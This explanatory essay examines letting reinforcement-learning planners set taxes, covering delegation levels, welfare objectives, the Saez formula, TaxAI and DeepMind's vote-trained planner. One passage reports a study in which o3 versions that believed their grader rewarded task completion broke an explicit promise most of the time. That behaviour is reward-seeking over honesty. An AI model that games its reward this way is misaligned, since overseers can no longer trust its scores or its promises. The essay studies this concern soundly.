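# Letting reinforcement-learning systems set taxes: goals, levers, data and risks

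## What would be handed over: taxes, learning systems and degrees of delegation

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and learns to favour the actions that scored well. Researchers have used it to play Go, steer robots and run the cooling in data centres. A smaller group has used it to set taxes, but only in simulated economies. The idea of choosing a simulated economy's policies this way goes back to at least 2004, according to Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* The best-known attempt is the AI Economist, developed by researchers at Harvard and the software company Salesforce.

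Legislatures normally write tax law. A government that gave some of this work to a learning system would have to decide which parts of a tax the system may change and who must approve a change before it takes effect.

### How a tax is built

Suppose a household has one earner, one child and a wage of $60,000 (all the figures in this example are invented). The tax base is whatever the government taxes, which here is wages but could be profits, wealth or spending. The law exempts the first $10,000, which leaves $50,000 of taxable income. Brackets divide that income into slices, with a rate of 10 per cent on the first $30,000 and 30 per cent on the rest. The household owes $3,000 on the lower slice and $6,000 on the upper one, or $9,000 in all. A child credit takes $2,000 off the bill itself, so the household pays $7,000.

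That is just under 12 per cent of its wage. Its marginal rate, the share of the next dollar that goes in tax, is 30 per cent. This is the rate that matters when the earner is offered an extra shift.

Exemptions and credits benefit households differently. Another $1,000 of exemption saves this household $300 but saves a household in the 10 per cent bracket only $100. Another $1,000 of credit saves each of them $1,000, as long as each owes at least that much tax.

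Now suppose the government raises the upper rate from 30 to 37 per cent. If its reported income stays the same, the household pays $1,400 more. But the earner now keeps 63 cents of each extra dollar instead of 70, a fall of 10 per cent, and may turn down overtime. The earner may also move a bonus to another year or take some pay in a form that is taxed less, which is lawful and known as tax gaming, or may hide income, which is evasion. Economists measure the combined effect with the elasticity of taxable income, which is the percentage change in reported income when the share people keep changes by one per cent. With an elasticity of 0.3, the household reports 3 per cent less income, or $1,800 less, and the government gains $734 instead of $1,400. With an elasticity of about 0.63, it gains nothing, because it loses 37 cents on each dollar no longer reported and collects only 7 cents more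 on each dollar that stays in the upper slice.

Official forecasts already try to allow for this. The usual tool is a microsimulation model, which calculates the tax bill of every person in a large set of anonymised returns. The returns don't show how people would react to a different tax, so modellers take estimates of those reactions from earlier research. As Brookings explains, the model at the Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, assumes that reported income falls a little as marginal rates rise, and falls more for high earners. Such models are fairly accurate for small changes to current law, but much harder to check for large ones. This matters for a learning system because a program that is free to search all possible taxes may choose ones far from current law.

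### Learning by trial and error

*The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) describes reinforcement learning as a loop. The program observes its surroundings, takes an action, then observes the new state and receives a reward, a number rating how things went. Over many rounds, it adjusts its decision rule, which maps what it observes to what it does, to increase its total reward over time. Machine-learning papers call this rule a "policy", which is confusing when the subject is government. A simple example is the video game Pong, in which the program moves a paddle to return a ball. A learning system that chooses tax settings is usually called a "planner".

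| Term | In Pong | In taxation |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Where the ball and paddle are | What the planner can see of the economy, such as average incomes and revenue |
| Action | Move the paddle left or right | Choose rates, exemptions or credits for the next period |
| Reward | A point for each ball returned | A score for how well society is doing |
| Decision rule | Which way to move for each position of the ball | Which tax settings to choose for each state of the economy |
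| Repeated trials | Thousands of rallies | Thousands of runs of a simulated economy |

The reward rates an action without specifying what the right action would have been. This is much of the method's appeal for taxation, because nobody needs to know the best tax schedule in advance, only how to score the results of each schedule the system tries. But a lot can go wrong with the scoring, because the score has to represent everything the government cares about.

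In modern systems the decision rule is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It gives an answer for any input, including conditions that never came up in training. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played well even from board positions that were not in its training. A planner would likewise produce a tax schedule in a recession unlike any in its training, but that schedule would not necessarily be good.

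Whittlestone and colleagues say the method works best with a well-defined environment that moves in discrete steps, a clear reward that the program can't easily game, quick and plentiful feedback, and a lot of computing power. Taxation meets the last condition and perhaps half of the first. People disagree about the reward. Feedback is the worst problem, because a real economy produces about one result per tax year. The household's tax above has five adjustable numbers (two rates, the bracket threshold, the exemption and the credit). If each could take 20 values, there would be 3.2 million possible schedules. A learning algorithm doesn't have to try them all, but it needs far more trials than any country could run.

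So the trials take place in a simulator, a model economy whose taxpayers are also programs. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes that researchers in this field have traditionally had "simulator omnipotence": they own the process that generates their data and can easily run it millions of times. Economists who study real tax changes lack this control. Rawat also warns that the method's successes depend on accurate simulators, and that training can settle on a poor decision rule without any outward sign.

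### What a government would have to specify

Two research systems show how much the handover can vary. *LLM Economist* (2025) is a simulation in which language models play both the planner and the workers. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes and extends TaxAI, a simulated economy of households that work, save and spend. The designers of both systems had to make the same six decisions, and a government would have to make them too.

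- The goal. This has to be a formula that turns everyone's income, work or well-being into one score, which economists call a social welfare function. The planner in *LLM Economist* maximises the total over all years and gives later years the same weight as earlier ones.
- The limits, meaning rules the planner may not break however much its score would improve. *LLM Economist* sets a minimum and a maximum for the rate in each bracket. A finance ministry would presumably want a revenue requirement as well.
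- The levers, the settings the planner may change. *LLM Economist* offers only the marginal rates. TaxAI's government also adjusts wealth taxes, a consumption tax and its own spending, which is a far larger grant of power.
- The data. TaxAI's government sees economy-wide aggregates and no individual households. A planner with access to individual tax returns could draw finer distinctions, at a cost in privacy.
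- The training economy. If the simulated earner above responds with an elasticity of 0.3, a planner will learn that a 37 per cent rate raises money. If the real earner's elasticity is 0.7, the same rate loses money, and nothing in the training score will give that away.
- The timetable. The planner in *LLM Economist* picks a new schedule at the start of each year. In the AI Economist, by Rawat's account, the planner acts once per tax period while the simulated workers act at every step in between.

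A government must also decide whether the system goes on learning once it is in use. If training stops on the first day and the designers switch off any random exploration, the decision rule is in effect a very long formula. The same data always give the same taxes, and auditors can run the rule on test cases before it applies to anyone. Governments already use short formulas of this kind, such as those that raise tax thresholds in line with prices. Approving a system that keeps learning is different, because the decision rule in force after a few years may differ a good deal from the one the legislature examined. But a frozen rule becomes outdated as conditions change. Whittlestone and colleagues consider frozen systems suitable only for tightly controlled, static settings, and they expect most applications that matter to need some continued learning. An economy is far from static, so a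 government would have to weigh the ability to inspect a fixed rule in advance against the benefits of letting the rule adapt.

### Three degrees of delegation

Delegation can stop at advice, extend to a band, or go as far as a mandate.

If the system only advises, it proposes tax settings and the legislature votes on them. Our household would keep paying 30 per cent after the system proposed an upper rate of 36 per cent, until a bill passed. This is the closest arrangement to present practice, in which politicians and officials write proposals and microsimulation models estimate their effects, but here the system would write the proposals.

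With a band, the legislature sets a range by law and the system can move the setting within it without another vote. If the range for the upper rate is 28 to 33 per cent, the system can raise the rate to 33 per cent at most. The household would then pay at most an extra 3 per cent of its $20,000 upper slice, or $600 a year, and anyone can work that out on the day the law passes.

Under a mandate, the system sets taxes directly until the legislature withdraws its authority. Whether the system sets the rate at 36 per cent or 45, people can only stop it by ending the arrangement.

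Advice, a band and a mandate differ in what happens when the legislature does nothing. With advice, the old tax stays. With a band, the new tax applies, but voters know the worst case. With a mandate, the new tax applies whatever it is. The distinctions are not always sharp. A band from 0 to 100 per cent is effectively a mandate, and a legislature that passes every recommendation unread gives the system more power than an advisory role implies.

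These degrees roughly match the forms of human oversight that Whittlestone and colleagues discuss. Under advice, people approve every decision. Under a band, they build constraints into the system at the design stage. Under a mandate, they can only monitor the running system and step in when something looks wrong. Whittlestone and colleagues worry most about speed, since a system that adjusts a building's energy use may make so many small decisions that no person can follow them. Annual tax changes leave plenty of time to read a new schedule, but it's hard to know whether the schedule is a good one, because its effects take years to show and nobody can observe what would have happened under the old one. Another of their concerns applies more directly to taxes. They expect economic pressure to let systems take more decisions without waiting for slow human input, so a government that begins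 with advice may find it hard to keep the system in an advisory role.

At every degree of delegation, including a mandate, people still choose the goal, the limits and the levers. Researchers call these programs "agents", meaning that the human designer is one step removed from each choice. The word doesn't make the program responsible for what it does, as Whittlestone and colleagues point out.

### Where governments stand at the end of 2026

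As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to let a learning system set a tax rate, threshold or credit, either within a band or under a mandate. A small pilot could exist without much publicity, but nothing suggests that one does.

Governments use AI widely in tax administration, the work of collecting taxes that someone else has set. Among the 58 jurisdictions in the OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), the share of tax authorities using AI rose from 9 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2023, with another 24 per cent introducing it. The most common purpose is to detect fraud and evasion, according to the OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026). Stenbøg (2026), in *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations*, lists five uses, each reported by at least two in five authorities: fraud detection, risk assessment, virtual assistants for taxpayers, help for officials who make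 administrative decisions, and recommendations for action. The last two influence what happens to individual taxpayers, but they apply existing tax law without changing it.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit for Congress, counted 126 active AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Most were for internal efficiency or for compliance and fraud work, and they included tools that answer taxpayers' questions and help to choose which organisations to audit. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that by September 2026 the agency had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The GAO audit also found that the agency's AI inventory left out several tools that help to build criminal cases, and that more than a quarter of the entries gave no information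 on how the agency would benefit. The IRS would struggle to supervise an AI system that changed tax rates when it can't fully list the AI tools it already has.

Property tax comes closest to real delegation. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the assessor's office values more than 1.8 million properties, and its model for homes uses LightGBM, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, according to Chi Hack Night (2021). The model estimates what a home is worth but does not set the tax rate or optimise a reward over time. Its estimates determine part of the tax base, and raising one home's value increases its owner's share of the total bill. People can also overrule the office, since a separate Board of Review has the final word on appeals. *Chicago Homeowners See Tax Burden Increase After Appeals Conclude*, from the Cook County Assessor's Office, reports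 that the board cut commercial values in Chicago by 17 per cent after the 2024 reassessment. In Senegal's capital, Justine Knebelmann, Victor Pouliquen and Bassirou Sarr have tested how accuracy, fairness and public acceptance change when an algorithm replaces officials' discretion in property assessment, an experiment that Speck (2026) presented in *IFS Working Paper*.

Taxing AI is a separate subject from letting AI set taxes, and in 2026 it is the more prominent debate. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes levies on data centres, chips, robots and tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other American politicians have floated similar plans, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. These proposals concern what to tax, and they leave the decision to legislatures. The two subjects would overlap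 only if a government let a planner set a token tax.

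## The goal: what the system is told to maximise

The best tax depends heavily on the score the planner is told to maximise. In the small economy worked out below, the best flat tax ranges from 0 to 80 per cent as the score changes, even though the people, their skills and their responses to tax stay the same.

### The usual candidates

Each person earns an income, pays tax, perhaps receives transfers, and ends up with some level of well-being, which economists call utility. Utility usually rises with what people can spend and falls with the work they do. Most proposed goals are versions of these:

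- Output: the sum of everyone's income before tax. A common variant is growth, which is this year's output minus last year's, divided by last year's.
- Revenue: the sum of everyone's tax.
- A weighted sum of utilities: g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + …, where u is a person's utility and g is the welfare weight on that person.
- The well-being of the worst off: the lowest u in the population, whatever happens to everyone else.
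- Equality times output: (1 − Gini) × total income.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) trained its planner on equality times output and, in separate runs, on a weighted sum of utilities, with each person's weight proportional to one divided by their income. *LLM Economist* also uses weights of one over income. *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) set its planners four tasks: growth, equality, an unweighted sum of utilities, and a mixture of all three.

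### A toy economy, worked in full

Without tax, four people would earn $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $140,000, which gives a Gini coefficient (G) of 0.5. The government taxes all income at one flat rate, t, and shares the revenue equally among the four. Taxes discourage work, so each person earns w(1 − t)ᵉ, where w is what they would earn without tax and e is the elasticity, here 0.25. At a tax of 60 per cent, people keep 40 cents of each dollar they earn. Since 0.4 to the power 0.25 is about 0.80, everyone earns about 80 per cent of what they would without tax.

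An output maximiser picks 0 per cent, because any tax lowers earnings.

A system that maximises revenue sets the tax rate t to make t(1 − t)ᵉ as large as possible. A higher rate takes more of each dollar but leaves fewer dollars to tax, and the two effects cancel when 1 − t = et, or t = 1/(1 + e). With e = 0.25, the rate is 80 per cent and output falls to 67 per cent of its untaxed level.

Equality times output depends on the Gini after tax. The tax reduces everyone's pre-tax earnings by the same proportion, so the Gini of those earnings stays at G. Collecting the tax shrinks the gaps between people to (1 − t) of their size, and the equal transfers don't change those gaps. The Gini of final incomes is therefore (1 − t)G, and the planner maximises [1 − (1 − t)G] × (1 − t)ᵉ. This peaks at t = 1 − e/(G(1 + e)), or 60 per cent, with output at 80 per cent of its untaxed level.

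The other goals depend on well-being, so they must account for the cost of effort. In the standard model behind this earnings rule, that cost is e/(1 + e) of after-tax earnings, or 20 per cent here. Well-being in dollars is therefore the transfer plus 80 per cent of after-tax earnings.

| Goal | Best flat tax | Output compared with no tax | Gini of final incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
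| Sum of well-being, equal weights | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Equality times output | 60% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Sum of well-being, weights of 1/untaxed income | 70% | 74% | 0.15 |
| Well-being of the worst off | 76% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Revenue | 80% | 67% | 0.10 |

At 60 per cent, the poorest person ends up with about $27,000 and the richest with about $68,000. Raising the rate to 80 per cent gives the poorest about $1,000 more but leaves each of the other three with less.

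Multiplying equality by output implicitly gives each person's income a welfare weight. With four people, the score equals 1.75 times the poorest person's final income, plus 1.25 times the next person's, 0.75 times the third's and 0.25 times the richest's. Small technical choices change these weights. Zheng and colleagues multiply the Gini by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of people, because the plain Gini of a small group can't reach 1. In the toy economy, this changes the weights to 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0, so an extra dollar for the richest person adds nothing to the score. The tax rate that maximises the score rises from 60 to 70 per cent. The correction matters in their simulations, which had four or ten workers, but would hardly matter in a country of millions.

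### The Saez formula

The economist Emmanuel Saez worked out in 2001 how welfare weights translate into tax rates. For a flat tax, the formula is t = (1 − ḡ)/(1 − ḡ + e), where ḡ is the income-weighted average of the welfare weights divided by their unweighted average. If an extra dollar matters equally whoever gets it, ḡ is 1 and the best tax is zero. If dollars left with taxpayers count for nothing, ḡ is 0 and the formula gives the revenue-maximising rate. In the toy economy, weights of one over income make ḡ 0.42, which gives the 70 per cent rate in the table.

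Real income taxes have different rates at different incomes. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, give the version for that case. The best marginal rate at income z is

T′(z) = (1 − Ḡ(z)) / (1 − Ḡ(z) + α(z) × e(z))

- Ḡ(z) is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than z, on a scale where the population average is 1.
- α(z) measures how many people earn about z compared with how many earn more. It is z times the density of people at z, divided by the share of people above z.
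- e(z) is the elasticity of people earning about z.

To see why it works, suppose the government raises the marginal rate on a thin slice of income around $100,000. Everyone above the slice pays a little more. Each extra dollar they pay was worth Ḡ to them and is worth 1 once the government shares it out, so society gains 1 − Ḡ per dollar. But people whose income falls within the slice now earn less, and the treasury loses the tax on the income they no longer earn. The rate is right when the gain equals the loss. With an α of 2 and an elasticity of 0.25, a Ḡ of 0.4 gives a rate of 55 per cent, and a Ḡ of 0 gives 67 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, a Ḡ of 0.4 gives only 38 per cent.

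So a dispute over a tax rate can be about values (Ḡ) or facts (α and e), and the formula separates the two. If a planner's reward is a social welfare function, that reward contains the same weights, but nobody can read them off the planner's decision rule.

The formula assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. This assumption fails when people trade. In the AI Economist's simulation, a higher rate on the top builder's income led that builder to buy less wood and stone, which cut the incomes of the poorer workers who sold them. Zheng and colleagues used the usual method to estimate an elasticity of about 0.87 from simulated tax data, but the formula gave the best results with a value of about 3.

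### Weights that no score can hold

Economists usually derive the weights from a social welfare function, but Saez and Stantcheva start with the weights themselves. To judge a small reform that leaves revenue unchanged, they multiply each person's gain or loss by that person's weight and approve the reform if the total is positive, without using an overall score for society.

These generalised weights can express moral views that utility leaves out. A libertarian weight rises with the tax a person already pays. A poverty weight is positive below the poverty line and zero above it. A government could also put zero weight on people who would work if benefits were less generous ("free loaders", in the paper's phrase) and full weight on people who can't work. If nobody changed their earnings in response to tax, standard utilitarian weights would lead to taxing everything and sharing it out equally,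 while libertarian weights would lead to no redistribution. When Saez and Stantcheva asked people online who most deserved a tax break, the answers fell between these two, as respondents considered both what taxpayers had left and what they had earned.

This approach suits a legislature that votes on one reform at a time, but it is a problem for reinforcement learning, which needs a numerical score. Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, proved that unless the weights have a utilitarian structure, they rank some tax policies in a circle. There are always four policies, all raising the same revenue, where the second beats the first, the third ties with the second, the fourth beats the third, and the first ties with the fourth. No reward can match that ranking, because the first policy would have to score higher than itself.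 Libertarian weights based on tax paid and poverty weights based on consumption both have this defect.

A government can still express some of these values consistently. Sher shows that a score works if it adds up an increasing function of each person's utility, and the function may differ from person to person. It could, for example, give extra weight to people from poor families. The circles also can't form when a planner has only one flat rate to raise or lower, so the problem grows with the number of levers.

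### Changing the goal in TaxAI

In TaxAI, a household's utility rises with the logarithm of its consumption and falls with the cube of its working hours. Mi and colleagues ran the simulation with 100 households and trained planners with seven learning methods. Each method also trains the households, so each method produces its own economy.

With GDP growth as the goal, one method, MADDPG, left yearly utility at 8.7 for the wealthiest tenth, −24.1 for the middle group and −25.6 for the poorer half. Only the differences between these figures are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. The wealthy held about six times as much wealth as the poor and consumed about 190 times as much. Early in training, households worked more and consumed less, and their savings gave firms more capital. This raised output, and the planner's reward measured only output.

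When the goal was welfare, the method with the highest welfare score (3,722) had a GDP per head of 2.8 million in the simulation's currency. Another method had a GDP six times as high but scored only 1,945. Low output did not guarantee high welfare either, since MADDPG had the lowest GDP and scored just 1,345.

Those figures compare different methods with the same goal. For the effect of the goal itself, we have to hold the method fixed:

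| Learning method | GDP per head, growth goal | GDP per head, welfare goal | Welfare score, welfare goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMFAC | 12 million | 2.8 million | 3,722 |
| MAPPO | 7.3 million | 7.3 million | 3,335 |
| HATRPO | 17 million | 17 million | 1,945 |
| MADDPG | 11 million | 1.0 million | 1,345 |
| IPPO | 16 million | 8.4 million | 1,036 |

Changing the goal from growth to welfare cut GDP by about 90 per cent for MADDPG. For HATRPO, MAPPO and two related methods, GDP was the same under both goals to the precision Mi and colleagues report. I think it's more likely that some of these planners barely responded to the change than that they all found taxes that served both goals equally well, because another method achieved nearly twice HATRPO's welfare. A government could therefore change its planner's goal with little effect.

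Goals that combine several measures are also hard to weight. The mixed task maximises growth, minus a weight times inequality, plus another weight times the sum of utilities. Growth is a figure like 0.03, while the utilities of 100 households can add up to hundreds or thousands. The weights therefore have to convert units as well as express values, and a legislature asked to approve a weight of 0.001 would struggle to tell whether it reflected a low priority or just a difference in scale.

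### What the scores leave out

Neither output nor equality times output includes the value of rest. In the toy economy, the best tax is 60 per cent under equality times output, but 67 per cent if the same rank weights apply to well-being instead of income. The 60 per cent figure is lower because it treats lost earnings as pure loss, although people who earn less are also working less.

Neither kind of score counts unpaid work. If a woman leaves a paid job to look after her father, output falls. A utility score counts only paid hours as work, so it treats the hours she spends caring for him as leisure. If a tax pushes her back to her job and her father into a paid care home, both her job and the paid care add to output.

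Public services are the most poorly represented in these goals. TaxAI's planner chooses how much the government spends, but household utility depends only on private consumption and working hours, and production only on capital and labour. Spending on schools or hospitals therefore uses up output without benefiting anyone in the model, so the goal of maximising welfare gives the planner no reason to fund them. The AI Economist avoids the question by returning all revenue to the workers in equal shares, and Saez and Stantcheva assume there are no public goods, for simplicity.

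A system told to maximise revenue ignores what taxpayers lose, and counts a dollar from a cleaner the same as a dollar from a banker. A system told to maximise the well-being of the worst-off person ignores losses to everyone else, so it would take $1,000 from the second-poorest person to give the poorest one cent.

None of these simulations includes people not yet born. TaxAI can run for 300 years, but the same households live through the whole period.

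### How much later years count

Most planners also have a discount factor, a number that reduces the value of later rewards. TaxAI's is 0.975 a year, so a benefit 30 years away counts for about 47 per cent of the same benefit now. Zheng and colleagues use 0.998 per step with 100 steps in a tax year, so each year counts about 18 per cent less than the one before. They chose a factor below 1 for its practical benefits in training and did not otherwise tune it. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in a real tax system the discount factor would determine how much today's taxpayers may leave for later ones to pay.

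Suppose a planner could borrow $1 at 4 per cent interest and repay $3.24 in 30 years. With the AI Economist's discount factor, the repayment counts as less than one cent today, so the planner borrows. With TaxAI's factor, it counts as $1.52, so the planner doesn't borrow. *LLM Economist* weights all years equally, so the repayment would count in full if the simulation ran that long. Effects after a simulation ends don't count at all, whatever the discount factor. The AI Economist's runs stop after ten tax years, so a tax's effects in year eleven don't change the score.

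### Why stronger optimisation makes omissions worse

An imperfect score can be harmless when the planner has little room to exploit its flaws. In the toy economy, maximising output and maximising the equally weighted sum of well-being both lead to a tax of zero, but only because zero was the lowest rate on offer. Suppose the planner can also choose negative rates, which subsidise work and are funded by an equal charge on everyone. A subsidy of 50 per cent raises output by 11 per cent but lowers total well-being by 3 per cent, because people work longer than the extra goods are worth to them. A subsidy of 100 per cent raises output by 19 per cent and lowers well-being by 11 per cent. A planner maximising output would raise the subsidy further, and the poorest person could not pay the charge.

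Any score reflects partly what the government wants and partly error. A planner that searches a few ordinary tax schedules mostly finds good ones, but if it searches millions, it also finds those with the largest errors, and these can score highest.

Some published rewards contain errors of this kind. TaxAI's growth task adds up yearly growth rates. If output halves one year and doubles the next, the rates are −50 and +100 per cent, so the planner scores +50 even though output is back where it started. TaxAI's equality task multiplies the Gini of income by the Gini of wealth, so perfectly equal incomes would give a perfect score however unequal wealth was. The formula in *LLM Economist* weights each worker's utility by dividing it by their pre-tax income. A worker with an income of 100 and a utility of 20 contributes 0.2, but if their income falls to 25 and their utility to 10, they contribute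 0.4. Zheng and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this problem by making the weights always sum to 1. Saez and Stantcheva warn more generally that weights that change with the tax can lead to results that are worse for everyone, so they hold the weights fixed while judging each reform.

I know of no report that a tax planner has exploited these errors. Planners of the TaxAI type do not model the grader; training just shifts them towards whatever scores well. Language models can also work out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each on documents stating that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another copy on documents stating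 the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when trained to believe the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when trained to believe it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. If a government trained a language model as its planner, a high official score would not show whether the model was pursuing the public's welfare or the score itself, because the two kinds of planner behave alike as long as the score measures welfare correctly.

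### Do legislatures do any better?

Supporters of delegation can fairly reply that legislatures also have goals but never write them down, and that successive majorities move taxes in different directions. In slides on their theory, Saez and Stantcheva (2014) observe that policymakers judge reforms and don't maximise a stated objective.

Economists can test the reply with the inverse method. They take a tax, the income distribution and the elasticity as given, and solve the Saez formula for the welfare weights that would make that tax the best one. In the toy economy, ḡ = 1 − et/(1 − t), so an existing tax of 30 per cent implies a ḡ of 0.89.

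Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, applied the method to the tax plans of four parties in the 2002 Dutch election, from socialists to conservative-liberals. Dutch parties submit detailed plans to an official forecasting bureau before elections, so the data are unusually good. All four parties gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor. Their weights on the rich were close to zero, and slightly negative in the main estimate. A negative weight means the top rate is so high that cutting it would raise revenue. Parties of the left and right differed less than one would expect from their speeches, and the weights of all four were close to those implied by existing taxes.

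So legislatures do have implicit goals, and some are hard to defend in public. I doubt that any of the four parties would have written into law that a euro matters more to a middle earner than to a poor one. The evidence for inconsistency is weaker. The method assumes that each party is optimising something, so it can produce weights to fit almost any tax plan, coherent or not. Odd weights may also come from chasing votes, which is why Jacobs and colleagues call them political weights. Or they may come from a wrong elasticity, since the negative weights disappear when a lower elasticity is used for top earners.

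The reply fails because a planner would optimise much harder than a legislature does. The Dutch parties barely moved from existing taxes. Starting from a tax of 30 per cent, a planner that maximised equality times output would go straight to 60. A legislature with the same flawed goal might try 32 and hear from carers, hospitals and everyone else the formula had left out, so its slowness protects people from its mistakes.

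A government can't solve the problem by giving the planner the weights implied by its current taxes, because the formula would then return those same taxes. The planner could also learn its goal from people's votes, but the votes would still have to be combined into one score. The inverse method is more useful for checking proposals. If a planner recommends a tax schedule, officials can work out the weights behind it and show legislators, before they vote, whose extra dollar counts most.

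## Taking the goal from people's votes

Instead of writing a social welfare function, a government could train its planner to win votes. The reward would be the number of people who prefer the planner's scheme to a rival one. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tried this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). They trained a planner to share out money in an investment game, then let new players vote on the result.

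### The investment game

Four people play ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the version of the game. Each player privately decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and the planner divides it among the four. The planner can't add money or hold any back, so its only lever is the size of each share.

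Koster and colleagues chose three rival schemes from political philosophy. A strict egalitarian scheme pays everyone the same amount. A libertarian scheme returns each player's contribution plus its growth. A liberal egalitarian scheme pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, on the view that people are responsible for their choices but not for where they started.

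Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the three poorer players each contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund holds 17 coins and grows to 27.2.

| Scheme | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

With equal shares, the rich player would have finished the round with 14.8 coins instead of 11.8 if she had contributed nothing. Real players noticed this, and their contributions fell over the ten rounds. The libertarian scheme encourages people to contribute but preserves the gap between rich and poor. Under the liberal egalitarian scheme, the rich player in this example gets back less than she put in. Rich players tended to hold back coins under that scheme, which left less to share.

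### Simulated voters, then real ones

The planner trained in simulation. Koster and colleagues used data from about 4,000 pilot participants to train neural networks that imitate human players. Each network predicts one player's next contribution from what everyone has received and contributed. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout divided by their starting coins, so simulated players tended to vote for whichever scheme gave them the higher ratio.

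The planner is another neural network that takes each player's starting coins and contribution in the current round and outputs four shares. Training over about five million simulated games adjusted its decision rule to win more votes against the liberal egalitarian scheme, which had beaten the other hand-written schemes in a simulated tournament.

New groups of four people then played ten rounds under the planner's scheme and ten under a rival, in varying order, and voted for one of them. The players then earned money in four more rounds. A scheme with three of the four votes had a 75 per cent chance of being used in those rounds, so nobody could gain by voting for the scheme they liked less.

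| Rival | Vote for the planner's scheme |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Planner trained on "rational" players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

Koster and colleagues report 2,508 players in the first three contests, although their vote counts add up to 3,260. The human referees were 61 former players who trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They practised on only three full games, so their defeat is weak evidence about what an experienced designer could do.

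The closest contest was with the liberal egalitarian scheme. An earlier version of the paper, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), breaks this vote down by inequality and also gives the simulated players' votes:

| Coins for each poorer player | Simulated vote for the planner | Real vote for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
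| 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The published paper pools the two most unequal versions, where the planner won 47.4 per cent of the vote, and reports no reliable difference. But its test could detect only a lead for the planner, not a defeat. In the most unequal version alone, the planner won 43.5 per cent of 372 votes. That looks more like a loss than a tie, though the evidence is weaker because players in the same group tend to vote alike. The simulated voters had predicted a narrow win for the planner in every version, so they picked the wrong winner in the most unequal one. They imitated people's contributions well but predicted the size of the planner's vote poorly.

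### What the planner learned

The planner's scheme resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that players who contribute less than about half of their coins get almost nothing back. This punishes free riders and gives the rich player a strong reason to contribute. The human referees were more lenient towards rich players and gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of their few coins.

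The "rational" version shows how much depended on imitating real people. Koster and colleagues trained this planner on simulated players who knew the scheme exactly and kept adjusting their contributions to earn more. It learned to pay the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes, and largely neglect the rich one. But real rich players soon stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and the poorer players lost out too. The scheme may have worked in training because a perfectly calculating player gives another coin whenever it brings back slightly more than it costs, however unfair the scheme is overall. When all four players started with 10 coins, the two planners' schemes were about equally popular.

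### The formula inside the votes

The voting rule in Koster and colleagues' method contains welfare weights, even though researchers don't have to write down an objective and the team argues that they don't have to choose one. Simulated players vote on payout divided by starting coins, so an extra coin counts five times as much for a player who started with 2 as for one who started with 10. These weights are close to the weights of one over income that other researchers wrote into their planners by hand.

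Votes also differ from welfare in that an extra coin helps the planner only if it might change someone's vote. The planner's reward changes little when a player almost certain to vote for it becomes richer or one almost certain to vote against it becomes poorer, so it gains most by pleasing players who could vote either way.

After voting, players said which scheme was fairer, which was better for the majority and which was better for themselves. Their answer about themselves was by far the best predictor of their vote, so the votes were not mainly judgments about justice.

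A government could instead ask people to judge outcomes for others and infer a formula from their answers. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study this for a family of formulas called power means:

[(u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p)

Here u is each person's utility and n is the number of people. With p = 1, the score is the average. As p falls, the worse off count for more, until only the lowest utility matters. Suppose a policymaker can give two people utilities of either 10 and 40 or 18 and 26. The first pair has the higher average. Choosing the second implies that p is below about 0.35. Further choices narrow the range. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that a manageable number of comparisons is enough to learn the formula, even if some of the judgments are noisy.

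Unlike a vote-trained planner, this approach produces a number that a legislature can read and debate. But a power mean depends only on how well off people are, while the scheme that won the elections depends heavily on how much each player contributed.

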